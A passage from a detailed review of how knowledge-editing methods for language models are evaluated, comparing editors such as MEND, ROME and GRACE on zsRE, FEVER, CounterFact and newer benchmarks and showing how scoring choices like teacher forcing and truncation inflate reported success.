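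The team attributes the difference to the inputs in FEVER and zsRE. These are typically short phrases with one subject, one relation and one object, so the model represents an edit input and its paraphrase similarly, and most other inputs differently. The cache was also sensitive to its threshold. Halving the threshold cut success to 70% on both datasets, while doubling it reduced accuracy by 25 points on FEVER and by 22 on zsRE, nearly all the accuracy BART-base had. On a harder version of zsRE, the cache scored 32% and MEND 66%. MEND evidently does more than look up stored edits, but its scores on the standard versions could not have shown that.

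### Larger models

The editors' scores differed more when Mitchell and colleagues tested larger networks. They applied zsRE edits to two versions of T5, a text-to-text Transformer that Roberts and colleagues had trained on a different set of questions. On the version with 2.8 billion parameters, MEND succeeded on 88% of edits, paraphrases included, and KnowledgeEditor on 3%. On the version with 11 billion, MEND succeeded on 89% and KnowledgeEditor on 4%.

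The team suggests several reasons for the collapse. KnowledgeEditor has to translate words into weight changes, which is a large step, and the network that computes the rescaling does not receive the gradient being rescaled as input. The rescaling is also a single rank-1 matrix however long the edit is, whereas MEND produces one rank-1 update per token and adds them up. The experiment did not test these hypotheses separately.

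The set-up may also have worked against KnowledgeEditor. To make the comparison fair, every method was allowed to edit only the feed-forward matrices in the last few blocks of the network. In its original experiments on zsRE, KnowledgeEditor had made its largest changes elsewhere, mainly in the attention matrices that control how much each word draws on the others. Mitchell and colleagues also trained it with a learning rate thirty times lower than De Cao's team had used. Neither difference can fully explain its results, since it still reached 95% and 98% on the small models under the same restrictions. An independent comparison, *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), also found KnowledgeEditor acceptable on smaller models and mediocre on larger ones, and reported that MEND scored above 80% on T5.

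The result for fine-tuning has attracted less notice. It succeeded on 58% of edits in the 2.8-billion-parameter T5 but on 87% in the 11-billion one, only two points behind MEND. It also caused no visible damage, with drawdown below 0.001. Mitchell and colleagues warn that drawdown may understate the damage done by every method, because the T5 models may not have finished learning to answer questions, in which case any edit also gives them a little extra training. Their case against fine-tuning is stronger on the passage-continuation task. Fine-tuning reached 80% success in a GPT-style model with 6 billion parameters, against MEND's 88%, and did about four times as much damage to the prediction of other text.

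MEND has continued to score high on zsRE. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports that it changed the answer to 97.71% of zsRE questions in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 98.47% in GPT-J (6 billion). A learned editor has an advantage on a dataset it has trained for. When *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, the available versions of KnowledgeEditor and MEND for GPT-2 XL had been trained on Wikipedia passages, so the ROME team trained additional versions on zsRE to make the comparison fair. Fine-tuning and ROME don't need this prior training.

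### How far the ranking depends on the baseline

The results of fine-tuning depend on the optimizer (the rule that turns a gradient into a step), the learning rate, the number of steps and which layers are updated. De Cao and colleagues chose the RMSProp optimizer after trying others, and they report one learning rate for both datasets.

Hase, Diab and colleagues gave the baseline more attention in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of which appeared as *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). They searched over optimizers, learning rates and numbers of steps separately for each dataset, and selected the best setting by the same criterion they used for the learned editors. They edited BART-base on zsRE and RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT-base, on FEVER. They also repeated everything with five separately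 trained base models, which neither of the 2021 teams reports doing.

Compared with a tuned optimizer, KnowledgeEditor no longer led on any of the measures that De Cao and colleagues had used to argue for it. On FEVER, the tuned optimizer succeeded on every edit and left 98.80% of other predictions unchanged, while KnowledgeEditor succeeded on 99.98% of edits and left 98.28% unchanged. On zsRE, the tuned optimizer was plain stochastic gradient descent, and it succeeded on 99.36% of edits against 84.73% for KnowledgeEditor. It also left more of the other answers unchanged (74.73% against 71.55%), and answers to reworded questions matched the new answer more often (94.44% against 89.26%).

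Learned editors can still do better on some measures. Hase and colleagues also trained KnowledgeEditor's architecture with a new objective, SLAG (Sequential, Local, and Generalizing), which teaches it to take several small steps instead of one large one. On zsRE, SLAG succeeded on 94.29% of edits, fewer than the tuned optimizer, but retained 80.48% of other answers, almost six points more. On another dataset, which they built from Wikidata, its success rate was ten points lower than the optimizer's, but its score on rewordings was twelve points higher. Which method is better depends on whether failing to make an edit matters more than disturbing other answers. They conclude that ordinary optimizers often do better than learned ones when only a single fact changes.

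These scores depend heavily on the test set-up. KnowledgeEditor retained 98.73% of other zsRE answers in its original test but 71.55% in Hase and colleagues' test, although both edited a BART-base model. The two teams trained their own base models and split the data differently. Hase and colleagues also wanted editors to correct wrong answers, which may require larger changes than promoting an answer the model already ranked second, as in the original test. Any of these differences could account for part of the 27-point gap. By comparison, the three methods in the later test differ by at most nine points on the same measure.

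Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, attributed much of fine-tuning's poor reputation to how editing researchers had run it. Those researchers usually trained a model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next. When Yang, Tang and colleagues instead made repeated passes over 1,000 zsRE facts, as in normal training, the success rate of one fine-tuning variant on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 rose from 75.30% to 99.70%. Another common variant stayed at zero, which they attributed to training on only the last token of each answer. These experiments involved many edits to one model, so they do not overturn the single-edit results of 2021. They do show the risk of ranking methods from any of these tables without checking how each team ran the baseline.

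### From a high score to a corrected model

The 2021 papers had practical aims. De Cao and colleagues wanted a cheap way of fixing bugs in models and argued for retain accuracy by pointing to production settings. Mitchell and colleagues describe the problem as issuing patches after deployment. A reader who meets scores of 98% or 99% in such papers will naturally infer that a method with a high score can correct the mistakes of a model in use. The inference needs five premises, and it fails if any one of them is false, however high the score:

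1. **The edits resemble corrections.** The tests mostly ask for a flipped verdict or one of the model's own lower-ranked answers, and the new answer is often false. Mitchell and colleagues call such targets "reasonable proxies" for real edits, because MEND also worked reliably when they tried it informally on actual errors with the true answers.
2. **The marking of answers is sound.** When the score counts an edit as successful, somebody who puts the question to the edited model should in fact receive the new answer.
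3. **The edit reaches rewordings and implications.** Users will not repeat the exact wording of the edit, and a changed fact usually changes others that depend on it.
4. **The unrelated inputs are demanding enough.** Most of the inputs used to check for side effects are random draws from the same dataset. An editor could leave these alone and still alter its answers about closely related subjects.
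5. **One edit at a time predicts many.** In the 2021 scores every edit starts from a fresh copy of the base model, whereas the maintainer of a deployed model would keep each correction and add the next. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) still tests editors on zsRE and FEVER, but with 17,000 or 20,000 edits to the same model.

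## Whether the edits correct mistakes

Maintainers usually edit a model either to correct something it learned wrongly or to update something that has since changed. Mitchell and colleagues give examples of both from a small T5 model. When asked who India's prime minister was, the model named another Indian politician, Satya Pal Malik, and an edit corrected the answer to "Narendra Modi". For the United Kingdom, it answered "Theresa May", which had been right until July 2019, and an edit updated the answer to "Boris Johnson".

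Most edits in the 2021 tests are arbitrary changes rather than corrections, because the experimenters picked the targets without regard to their truth. In one example, the question is where the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin was born, and the edit target is Addis Ababa, although she was born in Berkeley, California.

An editor handles these three acts in the same way. It receives an input and a target and computes the same kind of weight change whether the target is true or false. Mitchell and colleagues rely on this when they defend the Le Guin example as a useful test of changing a person's birthplace. If an editor can change the birthplace a model gives for her to Ethiopia, it can presumably change it to California.

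The weakness of this argument is that the model's initial predictions differ across the three kinds of edit. An outdated answer was once true, so many training documents probably repeat it, and the model may assign it a high probability. A plain error often concerns an obscure subject, and the model may favor the wrong answer only slightly over the alternatives. For an arbitrary change, the experimenter can make the edit easier or harder by choosing a target closer to or further from what the model already predicts.

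### What flipping FEVER's verdicts does

In the original FEVER test, every edit reverses the base model's verdict. De Cao and colleagues' model judged 77.1% of the 10,444 validation claims correctly, so an editor that always succeeded would make about 8,050 right verdicts wrong and correct about 2,390 wrong ones. Each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model, so these errors don't accumulate.

Mitchell and colleagues drew their FEVER targets at random instead. If they had drawn one target for each of the 10,444 claims, the edits would divide roughly as follows:

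| Effect of a successful edit | Every verdict flipped | Target drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict becomes wrong | 8,050 | 4,025 |
| Wrong verdict becomes right | 2,390 | 1,195 |
| Right verdict stays | 0 | 4,025 |
| Wrong verdict stays | 0 | 1,195 |

With random targets, only about one edit in nine corrects a mistake. The random draw also raises the scores of weak editors. About half the targets match the model's existing verdict, so an editor that did nothing would score about 50%. This holds even on paraphrases, because De Cao's team discarded every paraphrase that the base model judged differently from the original claim. Fine-tuning scored 76% in this test. If it preserved the verdicts that already matched, which is likely because it stops as soon as the model gives the target, it succeeded on only about 52% of the edits that required a change. By the same calculation, KnowledgeEditor's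 95% becomes 90%, and MEND's score stays above 98%.

KnowledgeEditor's score on FEVER is high enough to show that it corrected most of the model's wrong verdicts, even though the test mixes these corrections with other flips. In De Cao and colleagues' test, it failed on 1.2% of its edits, or about 125 claims. Even if every failure fell on a verdict that was wrong to begin with, it would still have corrected about 95% of those verdicts. However, a reversed verdict may contain very little information.

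### What a corrected verdict leaves out

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* includes the FEVER claim "The Lion belongs to the genus Vulpes." The claim is labeled false because *Vulpes* is the genus of foxes and lions belong to *Panthera*. If a base model judges the claim true, flipping the verdict corrects a mistake. But the editor receives only the claim and the word "false", which rules out one genus without indicating the right one. The edited model may connect lions with *Panthera*, with cats in general or with nothing, and the test cannot distinguish these outcomes because a true-or-false classifier cannot name a genus.

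What a flip teaches the model depends on the label and on the original verdict:

| FEVER's label | Model's verdict before the edit | What the flip does |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | Supplies a fact that the model had rejected |
| False | True | Removes a false statement and puts nothing in its place |
| True | True | Removes a fact and puts nothing in its place |
| False | False | Inserts a false statement |

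The model gains a true fact only in the top row. Half of the claims in this set are true, so if the base model's mistakes were spread evenly over true and false claims, about 1,200 of the 10,444 edits would be in that row. The real number is probably lower, because 73% of the training claims are true, according to Hase and colleagues, and a classifier trained on such data tends to accept false claims more often than it rejects true ones.

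zsRE questions do not have this defect, because their answers have to name something. An editor can correct a wrong genus in a question-answering model only if its target is the right genus.

### Whether the models held the facts

Even a flip in the top row corrects a factual mistake only if the model based its old verdict on something it had learned about the subject. It could instead have based the verdict on the wording of the claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to label FEVER claims without showing it any evidence. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. A leading system that read the evidence scored only about eight points higher.

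To find out why, they looked for two-word phrases that give the label away. They ranked each phrase *w* for a label *l* by

p(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ],

which is high when a phrase is both common and much more frequent under that label than elsewhere. Most of the top phrases for Refuted were negations. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, and for "yet to" the figure was 90%. In the development data, which the classifier had not trained on, these shares were even higher, at 90% and 96%. "Refused to", "failed to" and "unable to" showed the same pattern. The team traces it to the way annotators altered true claims to produce false ones.

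BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so some of its success could come from facts learned there. Schuster and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of wording by testing InferSent, an older network without such pretraining. With word vectors learned from a large body of text, it labelled 57.3% of the claims correctly. With random word vectors, which contain no information about the world, it labelled 54.1% correctly. They conjecture that world knowledge is not the main reason a classifier can label claims without evidence. This is good evidence that a classifier can label many claims correctly from wording alone, but it does not show how much BERT's pretraining adds.

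The base model in the editing tests is a classifier of this kind. De Cao and colleagues describe their set-up as closed-book fact-checking and Schuster and colleagues describe theirs as claim-only classification, but in both cases BERT reads only the claim. On the two-label version of FEVER, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 79.09% for a RoBERTa model that sees only the claim and 92.24% for one that also sees evidence. It treats the claim-only score as a sign of bias in the dataset, while De Cao's team treats a nearly identical score, 77.1%, as the accuracy of a model that relies on the knowledge in its parameters. Both interpretations may be partly right, but none of these papers measures how much of BERT's score comes from dataset bias and how much from knowledge.

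If the base model rejects a claim because it contains "did not", the model has no false belief for an edit to correct. The edit only makes an exception to the model's tendency to reject claims with that wording. KnowledgeEditor's exceptions were at least narrow, since about 98% of other verdicts stayed the same. If it had weakened the model's response to "did not" in general, many of those verdicts would have flipped too.

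Phrases of this kind help much less with zsRE, where the model has to produce a name. Before the edits, BART-base answered only 22.1% of the 27,644 validation questions correctly, or about 6,110, and the edits made each of those answers wrong by the dataset's standard. For the other 21,530 or so, the model started with a wrong answer and received one of its own lower-ranked answers as the target. Some of those targets must have been correct and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another, but De Cao and colleagues do not report how many were correct.

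The figure of 22.1% may slightly understate the model's accuracy, because zsRE lists one answer per question and some questions have several. Hase and colleagues mention a question asking what disease the American forester Gifford Pinchot had. The dataset lists only leukemia, although a person may have many diseases in a lifetime. When a question asks for a place, a city, region or country may be acceptable, so some answers marked wrong will have been correct at a different level of detail.

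Hase and colleagues found no sign that a model's guesses are easier to replace than its settled answers, a difference that would inflate zsRE scores. They treated consistency across rewordings as evidence of a settled answer, and its correlation with edit success on zsRE was −0.027, which is practically zero.

### Faulty items in the editing version of FEVER

The calculations so far assume that FEVER's labels are correct. This is roughly true of the original dataset, since Thorne and colleagues judged 91.2% of a sample of 227 examples to be correctly annotated. A few claims are too vague to label with confidence. Hase and colleagues point to "Los Angeles is known for its food", which is labelled false, and "L.A. Guns is a tattoo shop", whose truth depends on whether the name refers to the shop or the metal band.

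The version that editing researchers use is much noisier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, inspected 128 of its examples by hand and judged 42.7% of them incorrectly labelled. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between about 34% and 51%.

This does not contradict the earlier check, because the two teams counted different things. An editing item also includes rewordings and unrelated claims, and a mistake in either makes the item faulty. The examples that Chen and colleagues print are of this sort:

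- The edit is "Nicholas Brody is a character on Homeland", and the supposed rewording is "Nicholas Brody is a character at home." The translation software apparently took the title of a television series for an ordinary word.
- A string of Wikipedia section headings, "References" and "External links", appears as a fact that should change with an edit.
- The edit is about an actor who stars in *Daag*, and the supposedly unrelated claim is that *Daag* is a painting.

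None of these is a true claim that FEVER's annotators marked false. Most of the errors seem to have arisen later, when De Cao and colleagues produced paraphrases by back-translation and when researchers paired each edit with random claims. Chen and colleagues tried to remove faulty items automatically, with a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This lowered the share of faulty items to 26.5%. They then cleaned a set of 128 edits by hand.

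Noise on this scale penalizes careful editors. An editor would lose credit if it changed the verdict on the claim that Brody is on *Homeland* but correctly left unchanged the verdict on the sentence about his being at home alone. Chen and colleagues' method, EREN, stores each edit as a written note and uses an instruction-tuned model to decide whether the note is relevant to a new input. Its edit success was 81.5% on the automatically filtered set and 93.8% on the hand-cleaned one, though some of that gain may come from the hand-cleaned set having fewer edits (128 instead of 1,024). Still, a learned editor that scores 95% or more on rewordings of this quality may have partly learned to apply an edit to any sentence that looks similar.

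### True answers against the model's own alternatives

Hase and colleagues tested whether an arbitrary change is as hard to make as a correction. They ran their SLAG editor on zsRE with two kinds of target. One was an answer from the model's beam search, as in the 2021 tests, and the other was the true answer to a question the model had got wrong.

Making a model give the true answer is likely to require a larger change than making it give its second choice, because the true answer can start with a much lower probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BART gives its top answer a probability of 0.30, its second answer 0.25 and the true answer 0.001. To put the second answer on top, an editor has to raise its probability relative to the top answer's by a factor of 1.2, compared with a factor of 300 for the true answer.

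The editor's success rate was only about three percentage points lower with true answers than with beam-search targets. It fell from 97.41% to 94.46% on the edits themselves and from 97.03% to 94.45% on rewordings. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it means that the failure rate on edits more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5%. Accuracy on other questions dropped by about the same amount in both conditions.

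The editor's training also affected its success. When Hase and colleagues trained it on beam-search answers, as the 2021 teams had done, it succeeded on 91.19% of true corrections. Training on these easier changes evidently prepared the editor less well for correcting real mistakes.

Hase and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated how well editing methods fix models. The experiment supports this, but the overestimate is modest for this editor and varies by method. The table shows edit success when every target is a true answer to a question BART-base had answered wrongly. They built the second dataset from Wikidata, and the base model was right on only 10.21% of it.

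| Editor | zsRE | Wikidata questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned fine-tuning | 99.36 | 98.05 |
| SLAG | 94.29 | 87.59 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.73 | 74.57 |

Fine-tuning still corrects close to 100% of real errors, whereas KnowledgeEditor fails to correct a quarter of them on the harder dataset. One likely reason is that fine-tuning can keep updating the model until even an initially improbable answer becomes the most probable one.

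Mitchell and colleagues defended their generated targets as fair stand-ins because MEND had also worked on real errors, but they give no success rate for that check. They print individual cases, such as a model that credited Madonna with recording *Thriller* until an edit changed the answer to Michael Jackson. They chose these examples by hand, but they say the hard part was finding questions the unedited model answered correctly (it was right on only about a quarter), not finding edits that worked. Their claim that the generated targets are fair stand-ins is plausible for MEND. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that such targets are somewhat too easy, to a degree that depends on the editor.

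### Deliberately false targets

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", the 2022 paper that introduced ROME, responded to this criticism. It noted that existing tests often asked for answers the model already scored highly. It therefore introduced CounterFact, whose edit targets are false statements to which the model initially assigns a lower probability than the truth. Each item replaces the object in a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In one item printed by Chen and colleagues, the edit makes English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress.

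When a tool for correcting errors is tested by inserting errors, success can hardly come from anything except the edit. An unedited model is unlikely to output that Darrieux grew up speaking English. If the target is true, though, the model may already have been able to give it, perhaps under a slightly different wording. Chen and colleagues' base model, without any edits, scored 0% edit success on their version of CounterFact and 41.9% on FEVER, where half of the targets were true. Full fine-tuning reached 58.9% on FEVER after 1,024 consecutive edits, only 17 percentage points more than the unedited model.

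A false target also lacks the advantage of being the model's second choice, because it starts with a much lower probability than the old answer. The editor must also overwrite a fact the model has probably learned. In this respect, a CounterFact edit resembles an update, which also replaces a well-established answer.

A CounterFact edit resembles a correction less closely. When a maintainer corrects an error about an obscure person, the model may have no competing fact to suppress, and the new answer may agree with other things it has learned. A false target conflicts with what the model has learned. For example, a model may have learned that Darrieux was born in France and acted in French films, which makes the edit less plausible. We can't tell from CounterFact scores alone whether an editor would do better or worse on real corrections. It might do worse on CounterFact because of these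 conflicts, or better because the subjects are well known and the model represents them clearly.

False targets do not make the items cleaner either. Chen and colleagues found faults in 12.5% of the CounterFact inputs that should change with an edit and in 36.9% of those that should not, although the second group includes harder questions that they added. For example, the question of what language Darrieux speaks counted as unrelated to the edit about her mother tongue.

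### Errors found in the model first

A more direct approach is to find out what a particular model gets wrong and edit only that. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test, HalluEditBench, for Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B.

They began with 143,557 facts retrieved from Wikidata in September 2024, covering 26 topics in nine domains such as art, geography and health. They dropped every fact whose subject and relation had more than one object. Canada, for instance, has diplomatic relations with many countries, so a model could name a different country from the target and still be right. They turned the remaining facts into questions, put them to each model and kept the ones it answered wrongly. Llama2-7B made 12,619 errors, Llama3-8B made 13,210 and Mistral-v0.3-7B made 14,366. They sampled about 2,000 of these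 errors per model. An unedited model therefore scores 0% on these questions, and the target of every edit is Wikidata's answer.

HalluEditBench labels all of these errors hallucinations, without separating corrections from updates. Its leading example is an update that changes a model's answer for OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki. A score on the benchmark therefore does not show whether a method handles one kind of edit better than the other.

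Huang and colleagues tested seven methods. Five change the model's weights: ROME, its successor MEMIT, two versions of fine-tuning called FT-L and FT-M, and LoRA, which trains small additional matrices. The other two leave the original weights alone. ICE puts the new fact into the prompt, and GRACE stores edits in a separate codebook and applies them when a matching question comes in.

Several methods scored far lower than they had on the older datasets. FT-M had reached 99.98% on zsRE with Llama2-7B, but it corrected only around 60% of the verified errors in that model and about the same share in Mistral-v0.3-7B. MEMIT's score dropped similarly. From worst to best, the methods generally ranked FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, ICE and GRACE. The top two, ICE and GRACE, preserve the model's weights. Results also varied considerably with the model and the domain.

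Correcting a model's answer to the tested question did not always improve its answers to other questions about the same fact. Before any edit, some models that failed the original question answered correctly when asked about the same fact in another form, such as a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, so they already contained the fact. After editing, accuracy on these other forms often rose only slightly, and sometimes fell. GRACE, the best method on the original questions, lowered accuracy on all the other forms.

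Huang and colleagues attribute the older scores to datasets built without checking whether the model was wrong before the edit. Llama2-7B did answer 37.49% of the zsRE questions correctly before any edit, but a calculation from their figures shows that this can explain only a small part of the drop. If every answer that was right before the edit stayed right, the rest of the final score must come from wrong answers that the edit corrected. This gives a minimum for the share of wrong answers corrected, because the editor must have corrected more of them if some right answers were lost.

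| Method | zsRE accuracy after editing | Minimum share of wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 99.98 | 99.97 |
| ROME | 96.86 | 94.98 |
| MEMIT | 95.86 | 93.38 |
| FT-L | 53.82 | 26.12 |

More than half of FT-L's accuracy on zsRE could come from questions that needed no edit, so adjusting for them matters a great deal. The adjustment barely changes FT-M's accuracy. If these accuracies count whole answers, FT-M corrected nearly all of Llama2-7B's wrong answers on zsRE but only about 60% of the errors in HalluEditBench.

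Most of that difference must come from something other than the choice of wrong answers. The HalluEditBench questions may be harder to edit. The other main possibility is that the zsRE evaluation procedure, which comes from earlier editing research, counts answers as correct that HalluEditBench would count as wrong.

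## How an answer is marked correct

The second premise is that whenever an edit is scored as successful, someone who asks the edited model the question gets the new answer. Overly generous marking would make this premise false.

On FEVER the premise almost certainly holds, because a program that uses the classifier gets the same verdict that the researcher scored. On zsRE the model writes its answer as a string of words, one token at a time, so someone has to decide where the answer ends, whether to accept "Zürich University" for "University of Zürich", and whether a partly correct answer gets any credit.

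De Cao and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if BART's whole answer matched the target. This strict criterion suited BART, which had been trained on zsRE to write a short answer and stop.

### Token-by-token marking

GPT-style models continue whatever text they receive, and most editing researchers use them without training them on zsRE, so the models often don't begin with the bare answer. *SUIT* (2025) reports that LLaMA3's answers to zsRE questions began with "the" 4,902 times, with "a" 445 times and with "he" or "she" 477 times. *SUIT* sought to keep only facts that the model demonstrably knew before editing. Requiring the model to give the correct answer immediately, on the related test questions as well, left 144 of 19,086 items.

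Most researchers have avoided the problem by not letting the model write freely. Their usual score has three components:

- **Teacher forcing.** *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as joining the question and the correct answer into one input and running the model over it once. At each position the model predicts the next token after reading the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself.
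- **Truncation.** The marking covers exactly as many tokens as the target has. Anything the model would have written afterwards has no effect.
- **Match ratio.** The score for an item is the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly.

For a target with tokens a₁ … aₙ and a question x, the score is

(1/n) · Σ 1[ argmaxₜ p(t | x, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁; θ′) = aᵢ ],

summed over the positions i, where 1[…] is 1 if the most probable token t is the right one and 0 otherwise. In free generation, the model's own earlier tokens take the place of a₁ … aᵢ₋₁.

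Suppose, as an invented case, that an edit should make a model answer "University of Cape Town" when asked where somebody studied. The edit fails, and the model still connects this person with London. If the target has four tokens, the marking goes like this:

| Correct tokens supplied so far | Model's next token | Target token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | University | University | Yes |
| University | of | of | Yes |
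| University of | London | Cape | No |
| University of Cape | Town | Town | Yes |

The failed edit scores 75% against the target "University of Cape Town", although a user would read "University of London". The model gets the first two tokens right because many such answers begin with "University of", and the last because "Town" is easy to guess after "University of Cape". The model could have scored the same 75% before the edit.

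Unedited models get a lot of this credit. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) tested GPT-J on zsRE without editing it. The model scored 27.8% when marked token by token, but only 6.6% when it wrote 20 tokens and was marked on whether they contained the answer. GPT-2 XL scored 23.9% and 4.9%. Llama2-7B's score of 37.49% on zsRE before editing may include similar credit.

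If a model predicts every target token correctly under teacher forcing, it would also write the whole target in reply to the same input with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. Its first token would be a₁, so it would choose its second token after the same text as under teacher forcing and write a₂, and so on to the end of the target. Teacher forcing therefore overstates only the items that earn partial credit. If an editor scores close to 100% and users still get wrong answers, the cause must mostly be what the model writes after the target, or a change in the input.

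*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reported an early example of problems in the text after the target answer. After GPT-J was fine-tuned on 10,000 CounterFact edits at once, it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 99.4% of the time, but its free text had degenerated into repetition. The paper used only prediction scores on zsRE because the dataset has no text-generation tasks.

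### The same edits marked in two ways

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual scoring procedure with one closer to ordinary use. The paper introduced QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets: 3,610 from Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google), 11,313 from TriviaQA and 4,326 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which many editing methods need as input, and wrote a paraphrase of the question.

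The edit targets in QAEdit are the correct answers, and the team tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, so each edit corrects a mistake. There were 12,715 such questions for Llama-2-7B-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7B and 10,467 for Llama-3-8B. The team also took 10,000 items each from zsRE and CounterFact, but did not remove those the models already answered correctly.

The experiments covered six editors: FT-M, MEND, ROME (in a repaired version), MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. WISE keeps edits in a side memory, and a router sends each question either there or to the original weights. MEND could not run on Llama-3-8B, so there were 17 combinations of editor and model. Every edit started from an unedited copy of the model.

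In the realistic procedure, the prompt was a short instruction to answer the question, followed by the question itself. The model wrote freely until it produced a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. GPT-4o-mini then compared the answer with the target and marked it correct or incorrect.

Average edit success on zsRE was 95.6% under the usual scoring and 43.8% under the realistic procedure. Averaging each editor's zsRE results over the models gives these percentages:

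| Editor | Usual scoring | Free generation with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100 | 57.0 |
| MEND | 97.2 | 50.4 |
| ROME | 90.6 | 72.3 |
| MEMIT | 93.3 | 73.2 |
| GRACE | 99.3 | 3.5 |
| WISE | 93.5 | 8.8 |

GRACE and WISE pull the overall average down considerably, but the average for the other editors still falls from 95.1% to 64.4%. The ranking also changes. ROME had the lowest score under the usual marking, but under the realistic procedure it was less than a point behind MEMIT, the best of the six. Results also vary by model. For example, MEND kept 71.9% on Mistral-7B but only 28.8% on Llama-2-7B-chat.

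Nearly all of the drop comes from the change in marking rather than from harder questions. On QAEdit, the editors averaged 95.6% under the usual scoring, the same as on zsRE, and 38.9% under the realistic procedure. The change in marking may also explain much of the gap between zsRE and HalluEditBench, since FT-M's realistic zsRE score on Llama-2-7B-chat, 56.2%, is close to the roughly 60% it reached on HalluEditBench.

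### Prompt, decoding, metric and stopping point

Yang and colleagues then varied the parts of the procedure separately, using Llama-3-8B, five editors and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged as a path from the usual scoring to the realistic one, with each row keeping the changes above it:

| Marking procedure | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
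| Add an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Replace match ratio with a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For FT-M, ROME and MEMIT, the instruction costs about 6 points on average, free generation 11, the judge 7 and the stopping point 21.

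The size of each effect depends on what else has changed. Without the instruction, replacing teacher forcing with free generation did not lower FT-M's score and lowered ROME's by only 1.8 points and MEMIT's by 3.6, as one would expect of editors that already score near 100%. Replacing match ratio with a judge, again without the instruction, changed no editor's score by more than 6.5 points. But letting the model stop by itself, instead of truncating its output, lowered FT-M from 100% to 20.2%, ROME from 95.4% to 47.8%, and WISE from 70.0% to 4.6%. For the strongest editors, truncation therefore inflates scores more than teacher forcing does, although the paper's abstract singles out teacher forcing.

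The instruction can lower or raise the score. It makes the input differ from the wording of the edit, which lowers the score when marking stops at the end of the target. It also seems to prompt the model for a short answer, so when the model generates text until it stops on its own, FT-M scores higher with the instruction (52.8%) than without it (20.2%).

GRACE's score depends most on the input. Yang and colleagues say that GRACE and WISE do badly mainly because their models add errors after a correct answer. That explanation fits WISE, which lost 37 points at the last step, when the model was free to continue past the answer. But GRACE had already fallen to 0.3% before that step. One added line of instruction was evidently enough to stop most questions from matching its stored edits. This is also consistent with GRACE ranking first on the original questions of HalluEditBench.

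### Answers that run on

Deciding whether the text after a target answer makes the response wrong is partly a matter of judgement. Yang and colleagues give three examples. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. Another gave the target name, Mary Kom, then described her boxing career, which was irrelevant to the question. The third was supposed to answer "April 1st" and wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

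The first answer contains the new fact, though in a form unsuitable for a deployed model, while the third is nonsense. A judge that can only mark answers correct or incorrect cannot record this difference. The 43.8% is therefore better read as the share of usable answers than as the share of facts that the edits put into the models.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, object to the set-up for a related reason. Most targets in editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, while evaluation templates often allow answers of up to 512. They argue that a judge comparing texts of such different lengths will be biased. Answers can still pass this marking, though. Llama-3-8B must have answered 8,782 QAEdit questions acceptably before any edit, since the team removed that many from its test.

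Yang and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof that evaluation has serious faults, not an attempt to cover every editor and model. They left out methods that put the new fact into the prompt, and they diagnose the problem without offering a better editor. They say the controlled findings generalise to other models and datasets, but they measured the share of each cause only for one model on QAEdit, so the shares on zsRE could differ.

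### How far other results agree

The closest thing to a replication is in the same paper by Gu and colleagues, who marked one set of zsRE edits in three ways. They used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and three recent editors. AlphaEdit restricts weight changes to directions that should leave stored facts unchanged, RLEdit is trained by reinforcement learning, and UltraEdit needs no training. The table gives edit success in percent.

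| | Teacher forcing | Free generation, exact match | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.74 | 18.10 | 34.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 84.40 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 58.90 |
| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 56.60 |

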